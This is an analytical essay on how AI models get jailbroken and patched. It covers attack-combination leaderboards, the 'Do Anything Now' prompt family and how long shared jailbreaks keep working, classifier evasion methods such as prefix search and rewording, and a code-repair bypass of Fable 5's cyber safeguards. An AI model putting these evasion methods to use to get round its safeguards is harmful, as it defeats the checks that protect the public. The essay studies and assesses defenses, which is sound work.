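Expert hours are hard to compare across companies because the testers, their access and their goals differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization FAR.AI, instead used the same set of attacks on each company's flagship model in the summer of 2026.

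They began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some are ways to present the harmful request, such as placing it inside a fictional document. Others add a persona or a false claim of authority, encode the text, or send a prepared follow-up message. A computer combined these techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand.

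Each attack was first tested on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If it worked on at least half of the requests in a subject, it was then tested on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. Timm and colleagues counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one subject.

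| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had none. All these companies deploy their models centrally, so they could all use the same advantages, but two of them had done far more with those advantages. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of repeatedly testing and improving several layers of defense.

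The costs are estimates for an attacker who tests random combinations one at a time, drops the weak ones early and checks the promising ones on about a hundred requests. They cover only the fees for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Skipping the early screening would cost far more, raising the estimate for chemical weapons requests on Grok 4.5 from $102 to $719.

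The 385 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 exploit fewer than 385 separate flaws, because the red-teamer kept reusing a small set of techniques that tend to work. The random attacks also did well on much the same models and subjects as the chosen ones. A developer that dealt with those few techniques might block hundreds of the combinations at once. In the cost estimates, a near-duplicate therefore counts as less than a full discovery.

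### What zero out of 1,000 means

A model with no successful attacks in 1,000 random tries may still have many weaknesses. If a share p of all possible combinations works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − p)^1000.

If p is 0.3%, this is about 5%. By the usual statistical rule, we can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the combinations work. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. The true number may well be zero, but this test can't distinguish zero from 300,000.

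Timm and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that an attacker using their random search on an unbroken model should expect to spend at least $14,200 in each subject. That is more than a hundred times the price for Grok 4.5 in chemistry, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded criminal group. A human expert might be cheaper. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, the seven-hour biological jailbreak would have cost about $1,400.

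The automatic scoring also missed some successes. Reviewers who checked 600 responses by hand found that it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of the successes for every biological attack, an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be that even, because some biological jailbreaks of an older Grok model did pass. But the counts are probably too low, especially in biology. For the stronger models, the reviewers found no real jailbreaks among 100 responses from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7.

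### Why experts broke a model that passed

The UK institute found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before the launch on July 9, 2026, but FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13. The tests were very different, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

FAR.AI chose its attacks in advance and didn't revise the ones that failed. The institute's experts could spend hours revising an attack while watching how the safeguards reacted, and revised attacks beat most defenses that look perfect against fixed ones. FAR.AI also tested after launch, when OpenAI had already worked to block the reported jailbreaks. So the model may have resisted common techniques in July and still had flaws that a patient expert could find.

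GPT-5.5 had the same pair of results. The institute found a jailbreak in six hours, and FAR.AI found none. Leaderboard results like these help identify badly defended models, because almost anyone can use an attack that works without adaptation. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is well defended. Timm and colleagues present their standard as a minimum and plan to add adaptive attacks in later versions.

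### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI's tests also show how one company's defenses changed between two releases. Among the expert-chosen attacks, 10 were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, tested in the week of June 29, and none were on Grok 4.5, tested two weeks later. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and the random attacks found more overall.

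This is what one would expect if SpaceXAI added protection specifically for biology. A classifier trained to recognize dangerous biology can stop many different techniques because it looks at the subject of the conversation, but it would not block a question about explosives that uses the same technique. Such a fix would generalize well across techniques but badly across subjects, which also fits the gap between biology and other harms in the institute's timings.

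But this comparison is weaker than a test of a single patch, because Grok 4.5 is a new model and training may have changed many things at once. FAR.AI also allowed it longer answers than Grok 4.3. And ten jailbreaks is a small number to start from, given how many biological successes the scoring missed.

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques before using them because they expected the exact prompts to do worse. They say that companies patch widely circulated prompts, but that the underlying mechanism still works in a new form. The results for Grok and Gemini support the claim about mechanisms, since hundreds of attacks built from mostly public ideas got through. FAR.AI didn't run the original prompts alongside the rewritten ones, so its results can't show how much the patches protected against exact copies.

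### Bounties and the classifiers they test

A bounty pays people for each flaw they report, which attracts attackers a developer would not have thought to hire. Anthropic has relied on bounties to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are safety classifiers named after the written "constitution" that defines what content to block. Anthropic introduced them after thousands of hours of red-teaming and first deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Davies's team also attacked these classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix the flaws it found.

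Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026. Timm and colleagues cite it as an example of a monitor that reads the model's internal signals as well as its input and output text. Such monitors can be harder to fool because an attacker must disguise both the text and how the model processes it.

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security. Fable 5's classifiers route suspicious cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that with this routing Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A jailbreak therefore had to get past the classifiers to give an attacker more than Opus 4.8 already offered.

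Zero successes in 1,000 hours has the same limits as zero in 1,000 attacks, because it is still consistent with one universal jailbreak per 333 hours of similar work. If the public then spent 10,000 hours (an invented figure) attacking the model with equal skill in its first weeks, it could find as many as 30. Most users are less skilled than bounty hunters, but there are far more of them.

A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced a bypass within days of the launch. According to Kovacs at the news site SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the published outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The announcement doesn't disprove the bounty result, because announcing a bypass on social media is quite different from producing a universal jailbreak that meets a bounty's criteria. Reports of successes and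 failures are hard to compare unless both state how many requests an attack has to work on and how useful the answers must be.

### How much a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak matters less if it makes the model less capable. Attackers often hide a request in a complicated code, and decoding it takes effort that the model could have put into the answer. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the "jailbreak tax". A developer might hope that better filters would push attackers toward more complicated and less useful jailbreaks.

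Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss at Anthropic in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bounty, government testers and published papers, and applied them to five sets of mostly biological questions that the models would normally answer. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. One reason is that stronger models can read codes that weaker ones can't.

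The loss was larger on questions that need reasoning than on questions that mostly test memory. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost about 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may therefore still reduce performance on long, difficult projects more than the main results suggest. But the GPT-5.6 jailbreak barely changed performance on CyberGym, so this isn't true of every attack.

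Zhu and colleagues also tested 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, using 25 harmful biology requests. Most hardly ever got past it. Some complicated codes got between 52% and 92% of requests through, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third, so for these attacks the classifier did force a trade-off between getting through and getting a good answer.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated method that the UK institute published in February 2026, avoided the trade-off. It searches for a short text that, placed before a request, gets the request past the classifier. It evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of requests, though these rates may include requests that the model then refused. It reduced the model's ability by less than 5%, because the question stayed in plain language. So Anthropic's classifiers had made most known jailbreaks useless by 2026,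 but the most sophisticated attackers lost almost no answer quality.

### Patience, secrecy and skill

Paid testing ends when the money or the contract runs out, but someone who attacks a model for fun or out of a grudge may continue for months without pay. A seven-hour test can't reveal a flaw that takes 200 hours to find, and a bounty's total hours are split among many people, each of whom may give up early. Tests for universal jailbreaks also leave out attackers who want the answer to one question and are willing to build an attack just for it.

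Bounties and competitions also miss the jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves. Someone who finds a durable jailbreak may prefer to save it, sell it elsewhere or avoid a program's secrecy terms. 0DIN, a bounty program for AI flaws, says in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that it already held 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when a single bypass became news. 0DIN earns money from such reports, and the 11 may not all be universal, but the public record evidently covers only part of what people have found.

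Skill may be the hardest of these to allow for. About 6% of FAR.AI's random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those one experienced person chose. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the shares were about 2% and 46%. A different red-teamer might have done much better or worse. Each of the UK institute's timings also comes from only a few people, and others might have been much faster or slower.

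Testers also improve with practice. OpenAI's private testers have worked on several launches and bring their knowledge of its safeguards to each new model. If they need as many hours to break a new model as they did a year earlier, the defense has improved, because the extra experience would otherwise have made them faster. The skill of the best attacker matters more to the public, and that person may never have taken part in a test.

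## How long jailbreaks last in public use

Expert tests measure how long a jailbreak takes to find, but not how long it keeps working once people share it. Most of the public evidence on that dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was new, people posted their jailbreaks openly, and OpenAI offered dated versions of its models that researchers could compare.

### "Do Anything Now" and its descendants

The "Do Anything Now" prompt told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced the earliest copy they could find to a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023. About a month later, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on the chat service Discord. People kept rewriting the prompt, and one popular successor, about twice as long, combined the role-play with several other tricks. The original family stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because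 OpenAI had patched it.

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on forums and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those sites had labeled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, but loosely. When Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked prompts from this collection for *JailbreaksOverTime*, they found that about two-thirds were harmless, written for a single purpose, or otherwise not universal jailbreaks.

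Most jailbreaks hardly spread. Shen and colleagues sorted the 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these circulated for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the 11 largest families. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt whatever works, but in their tests the large families worked only slightly better. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, jailbreaks from the large families succeeded 69% of the time and a sample from the small ones 64%. Many jailbreaks therefore probably stopped appearing in public while they still worked.

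### Online for 240 days

Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for over 240 days, but it may not have worked that whole time. The tests used model versions that OpenAI had frozen in March 2023, so they only measured how well the prompts worked on those versions, and a jailbreak can stay online after it stops working. Hostile text on web pages can also stay up without having much effect. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested prompt injections found on real pages, and they took effect in only 5 of 800 trials on closed commercial models.

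To find out how the jailbreaks aged, Shen and colleagues also ran them on later versions of GPT-3.5.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Forbidden questions asked plainly | Average of 55 jailbreaks from large families | Best of the 55 | Average of 129 jailbreaks from small families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

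Almost nothing changed between March and June, and then most of the jailbreaks failed together in the November version. That version wouldn't even add 1 and 1 if the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks, so OpenAI had probably added something that recognized the jailbreak itself. By November, someone using an old jailbreak was four times less likely to get an answer than someone who simply asked. (The plain success rate is high because the questions include requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered anyway.)

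In the November version, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks from large families succeeded less than 10% of the time. If all 55 worked in March, their half-life was about four and a half months, though they stopped working in a batch rather than at a steady rate. How long a jailbreak lasted therefore depended more on the date of the next release than on the jailbreak's quality. Someone who found one in April could have used it for about seven months, while an equally good one found in October would have lasted a few weeks.

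The patch was much weaker against reworded jailbreaks. Changing a tenth of the words raised the best success rate from 48% to 86%, and different kinds of rewording raised the average from 10% to between 27% and 39%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewrites to improve on the original. The amateur defenders in the Tensor Trust game had the same problem.

Three of the 129 jailbreaks from small families still worked more than 80% of the time in November without rewording. Two of the three came from Discord, where some users asked others not to repost jailbreaks in public, to avoid detection. One Discord family took 109 days to reach public websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Secrecy may well make jailbreaks last longer, as it does with software exploits, but three examples are too few to establish this.

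### One jailbreak on two models

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made one of the earliest direct measurements of how a silent central update affects a known jailbreak. They applied the jailbreak with the most votes on JailbreakChat, a website where users rated jailbreaks, to 100 sensitive questions and checked by hand whether each model answered.

| Model and type of question | Answered in March 2023 | Answered in June 2023 |
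|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4, asked plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, asked plainly | 2% | 8% |

The same company updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over the same three months, but only GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak. The small change in GPT-3.5 agrees with Shen and colleagues' results for the same versions.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had patched this particular jailbreak in GPT-4, because the model had also become stricter about questions asked without it. The jailbreak multiplied the number of answers by almost four in March and by about six in June, so its relative effect grew. GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions in general. When Chen and colleagues told it to give its answer in a particular format, it complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. A role-play jailbreak consists mostly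 of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less reliably may resist it for reasons unrelated to safety.

The update also did not protect everyone at once. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, OpenAI still offered the March versions to programmers, so an attacker could keep using the more vulnerable GPT-4. A central patch protects everyone only if the developer also withdraws the old version.

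### A classifier that trains on its own labels

These studies compared only two or three versions, so they could not follow attacks from week to week. Piet and colleagues built a dataset to do this. It covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks, along with 19,650 harmless requests from WildChat. Roughly 900 of the jailbreaks came from dated posts in Shen and colleagues' collection. To simulate the other 3,000, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks for each day from a set of 76 from JailbreakChat. They chose some by total votes, to imitate novices, and others by how fast the jailbreaks were gaining votes, to imitate enthusiasts.

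Different jailbreaks were most common at different times. A safety classifier trained on the first month's data and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the classifier every week on its own labels. People labeled only the first month of prompts. After that, the current version labeled each week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as having people label every prompt.

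Training the classifier on its own labels could easily have gone wrong, since any labeling mistake becomes training data. It worked because new jailbreaks looked enough like old ones for the classifier to label nearly all of them correctly. When people labeled only the first week of data, the method could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when people kept labeling new data. When it was also retrained monthly instead of weekly, it did practically no better than a classifier that was never updated.

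The main result probably overstates how well the defender does. Most of the dataset consists of the same 76 jailbreaks with different harmful questions attached, so the classifier soon sees familiar text. Each of the 76 enters the dataset on the day it drew the most votes, so the test can't show how long a jailbreak would go unnoticed while only a few people used it. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the classifier, an assumption that made many other defenses look better than they were.

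Even a false positive rate of 0.1% can be a burden. If one request in 10,000 were a jailbreak (a hypothetical figure), the classifier would block about ten harmless requests for each jailbreak it caught.

### Recognizing jailbreaks by their effects

A classifier that trains on its own labels may mark a very different new jailbreak as harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues' second method tries to detect universal jailbreaks by what they do, regardless of their wording.

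When the main model gives a harmful reply, a language model splits the user's prompt into the jailbreak and the harmful question. The system attaches the jailbreak to ten other questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the jailbreak universal.

This method needs no training examples. It caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful reply, and 81.5% of all attempts. Its false positive rate was 1%, ten times that of the retrained classifier, so Piet and colleagues recommend it mainly for flagging possible new threats to human analysts.

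Its advantage appeared on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were not in the dataset. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one kind and 79% of the other, while the retrained classifier caught 10% and 14%. It missed many of the others because they contained nonsense text that the language model couldn't separate from the question. In the ordinary data, it missed weak jailbreaks, jailbreaks that worked for only one question, and some that were too long for the test model to read. Some of its false positives were harmless requests with words such as "wound".

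The two methods complement each other fairly well. More than half of the jailbreaks that the classifier missed produced a harmful reply, and the second method caught three-quarters of those.

This is encouraging for defenses such as the one in *Rapid Response*, which can learn from a single example, but only after a developer detects one. A developer that catches half of the successful uses of a new jailbreak will usually have an example after the first few uses. But the method can only examine replies that a filter has already flagged as harmful, and Piet and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool as the filter. When Shen and colleagues tested this tool in 2023, it lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks on malware questions only from 64% to 59%. A calm technical answer can be dangerous without looking offensive. The tool may have improved since, but a developer worried about cyberattacks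 would need a filter that detects dangerous help.

### Are jailbreaks becoming more complex?

If patches force attackers to invent more elaborate tricks, jailbreaks in real conversations should become more complex over time. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for this trend in 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. They measured length, variety of vocabulary, predictability and several other features, and found that jailbreaks were about as complex as ordinary conversations.

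Only WildChat had dates over a long enough period to show a trend. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, but the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, when OpenAI updated its models. Creo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users are stuck at a certain level of sophistication while defenses improve, and that there is no endless arms race.

Creo and colleagues' definition of a jailbreak is too weak to support this. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's message and the reply as toxic. This would include an exchange of insults but miss a polite request for help with a weapon that received a polite answer. Shen and colleagues found that only 0.01% of replies to jailbreaks from the original "Do Anything Now" family were toxic, so Creo and colleagues' count would include almost none of the conversations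 that used the most famous jailbreak of the period.

The June 2023 improvement has the same weakness. GPT-3.5 was almost as easy to jailbreak in June as in March, so the fall in toxic replies can't simply mean that jailbreaks had stopped working.

The prompts Shen and colleagues collected suggest that attackers responded to updates. The jailbreaks were on average 1.5 times as long as the other shared prompts, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions. But longer jailbreaks didn't work significantly better, so some of the added text may have been useless.

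### Evidence since 2023

More recent jailbreaks from public forums seem to work much less often. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 exploits that people shared between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The exploits succeeded in 2.0% of attempts overall, ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet.

The 2% success rate isn't directly comparable with the 69% from 2023, because Gasmi and colleagues tested each exploit in 71 rewritten forms. Many of the rewrites may have stopped the exploit from working, and a real attacker would keep only the forms that worked. With about 14,000 combinations per model, a 2% success rate still means roughly 280 successes on a typical model. Their system is designed to retest exploits after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would directly measure how long they last, but the published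 results cover only the first test.

Old jailbreaks can also stop working without the model becoming safer, so a short lifetime is not proof of a strong defense. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search to attack four generations of Google's Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks carried over from one generation to another. New attacks succeeded 19% of the time on Gemma 2, 34% on Gemma 3, and 12% on Gemma 4. A jailbreak saved from Gemma 2 would probably have failed on Gemma 3, even though Gemma 3 was easier to break with new attacks. This was a laboratory test with only three runs per model.

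Results for commercial models are just as uneven. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four model families and found that attack success rose by 8% for GPT and 10% for Claude but fell for the other two. For GPT, text attacks became slightly less successful, while attacks that included images became much more successful. According to *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, very common jailbreaks sometimes still work on new models.

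### What outsiders can't see

WildChat users get free access to a chatbot after agreeing that their conversations may be published. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes the resulting dataset as probably the best public one of its kind, but not representative of ChatGPT users. A criminal with a valuable jailbreak has an obvious reason to avoid a service that may publish it. The later data are also less reliable. A larger version of WildChat has huge, unnatural spikes in activity, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) limits its main analysis to conversations from before September 2024.

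Forum data leave out jailbreaks that people don't post. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks shared by 803 accounts, but far more people try them. The figures in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, imply that about a third of the men and a sixth of the women had attempted one. Many did so out of curiosity or for fun, and most of their attempts were probably never made public.

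Developers have far better records, but they too can miss a successful jailbreak if no filter flags the reply and no user reports it.

Outsiders also can't see how long the developer takes to fix a jailbreak. "Do Anything Now" was on Reddit by January 8, 2023, and the version of GPT-3.5 that resisted most of the shared jailbreaks came out on November 6, 302 days later. If OpenAI learned of the prompt in January and had no other defense, the fix took about ten months. But Shen and colleagues tested the models OpenAI offered to programmers, and the company may have blocked the prompt on the ChatGPT website much earlier. It may also have known for months how to fix the model and waited for the next scheduled release.

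## Two patch cycles in detail

For most jailbreaks shared in 2023, nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company learned of them or began fixing them. Two later cases have dates for nearly every step. In one, Anthropic patched a bypass of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards while the US government kept the model off the market. In the other, OpenAI closed a leak in ChatGPT, and the researchers who had reported it bypassed the fix within about eight weeks.

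### Fable 5 from launch to return

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever used. Anthropic published most of the dates below. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the rest from accounts by people on the various sides.

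| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Same week | A well-known jailbreaker claims to have bypassed Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells US officials that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
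| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new safety classifier |
| August 7 | Anthropic loosens the biology classifier |

The controls covered every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for all users. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the models were offline by 10 p.m. Fable 5 remained unavailable to users for more than 18 days.

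Mythos 5 returned first to organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of these organizations at any time (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

The public jailbreak claim seems to have played little part in this. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic argues that Pliny the Liberator had only got the model past its conversational refusals, which left the separate classifiers intact. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) took the claim at face value and wrote that the restriction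 on cyberattacks had lasted only days, but he offered no test of his own. Anthropic was judging its own product, so its review doesn't settle the matter either.

### How serious was Amazon's bypass?

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was one of the few people outside the companies and the government who had read Amazon's report when the controls took effect, because Anthropic had asked for her opinion. She describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave several models open-source programs with known flaws and new programs with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into test scripts. Since a repair shows where the flaw was, an attacker could use the same approach to look for weaknesses.

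In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

Moussouris argued that the finding should never have led to export controls, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely good. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so the number of signatures adds little to the technical case.

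The government's side is harder to assess because, as Just Security noted in June, the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Reporters did see copies of the letter. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. An administration official gave a more immediate reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed a jailbreak.

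A senior White House official also told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings and that the government had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. People close to Anthropic disputed this and said the company got 90 minutes, according to We Got This Covered, which relayed the Politico report. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had played down the jailbreak when officials raised it.

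The bypass may have been only part of the reason for the controls. Semafor linked them to fears that China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. On June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released a letter asking the Commerce Department for the factual basis for the controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that a month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required. The severity of the government's response is therefore weak evidence of how serious the bypass was.

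If the National Security Agency did verify the findings, that would show that the bypass worked, which Anthropic never denied. But for the flaws in Amazon's report, the bypass appears to have given attackers nothing they didn't already have.

Anthropic's comparison is limited, though, because a test can't distinguish a weak model from a strong one if both solve every problem. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. On harder code, the same kind of repair request might have led Fable 5 to reveal flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability, but its published results cover only the flaws in the report. The public evidence makes the controls look excessive, but it doesn't show that the bypass was harmless on every target.

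### What the patch cost

When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment after July 1 would therefore probably get much the same help as before, from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5. The patch limits attackers only on harder tasks, where Fable 5 would have done better than Opus 4.8.

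Anthropic's classifiers divide cybersecurity requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. Searching for security flaws is ambiguous, because attackers and defenders both do it. The classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, plus a safety margin of probably harmless ones. This margin is much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin gives the classifiers room for error. A weak jailbreak may make a request look slightly safer than it is, but if the classifiers allow only requests that look very safe, the attacker gains access only to harmless work near the boundary. Unlocking the dangerous tasks takes a much stronger jailbreak. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 in the weak category, although it says such jailbreaks sometimes reach ambiguous tasks too. A wide margin can therefore increase the number of reported jailbreaks while reducing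 the harm they do, since researchers may count a bypass even when the blocked request was harmless.

The new classifier blocks more coding requests from ordinary programmers, though Anthropic does not say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She argues that attackers kept working with GPT-5.5 and other capable models.

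Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of Fable 5 customers' data so that it can study and stop jailbreaks, though it says the policy has real downsides with customers. The data should help Anthropic notice exploits that nobody reports. As in the queue example, this may shorten the exploits' lifetimes more than faster retraining would.

### What "over 99%" leaves open

Anthropic's figure applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". The company doesn't say how many prompts it tried or how much they differed. It says the few answers that get through may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

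In June, Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The fix did weaken the model for defenders. Whether it is meaningful depends largely on how well it blocks variants of the exploit, and no figure for that has been published.

The fine-tuned classifier in RapidResponseBench gives a rough idea of how much protection a patch can lose when attacks change. It cut the success rate of changed attacks by a factor about 16 times smaller than for known ones. If Anthropic's classifier cut the reported technique's success rate 100-fold and lost the same share of its protection on variants, it would cut their success rate about sixfold, and roughly one variant in six would still get through. This is only an illustration, because the two classifiers protect very different models and the 16-fold figure is imprecise.

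Anthropic's classifier may generalize better because it targets a behavior, however the user words the request. But that behavior is repairing faulty code, which programmers ask for all the time. Unlike ciphers, repair requests contain nothing that distinguishes attackers from most honest users, so teaching the classifier to block each new variant will probably also block some legitimate work. A fix that covered all the variants could make Fable 5 much less useful for programming.

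Other tests of Fable 5 don't fill this gap. Researchers at CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. That verdict is surprising for the old safeguards, but it doesn't show how often variants succeed. In its leaderboard tests, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but it used plainly harmful requests in various disguises, whereas Amazon's researchers asked for something that looked legitimate.

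A better test would use new programs with planted flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find. Outsiders would write their own repair requests, and the testers would count how often Fable 5 revealed the flaws. The testers would also have to measure how many ordinary repair requests the classifier blocked, because a classifier that blocked every request could get a perfect score.

### Loosening the biology classifier

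Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, including many about everyday health, and relaxed the classifier later. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The update came out 59 days after launch.

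Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology benefit most from the 85% cut in reroutings. Fable 5 still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so the company says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Such a cut could come from a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dangerous questions, which wouldn't reduce safety, or from one that simply blocks less, which would let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it improved the classifier's accuracy and checked that it still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research. But it didn't publish how well the old and new versions resist jailbreaks, so outsiders can't tell how much the change weakened protection.

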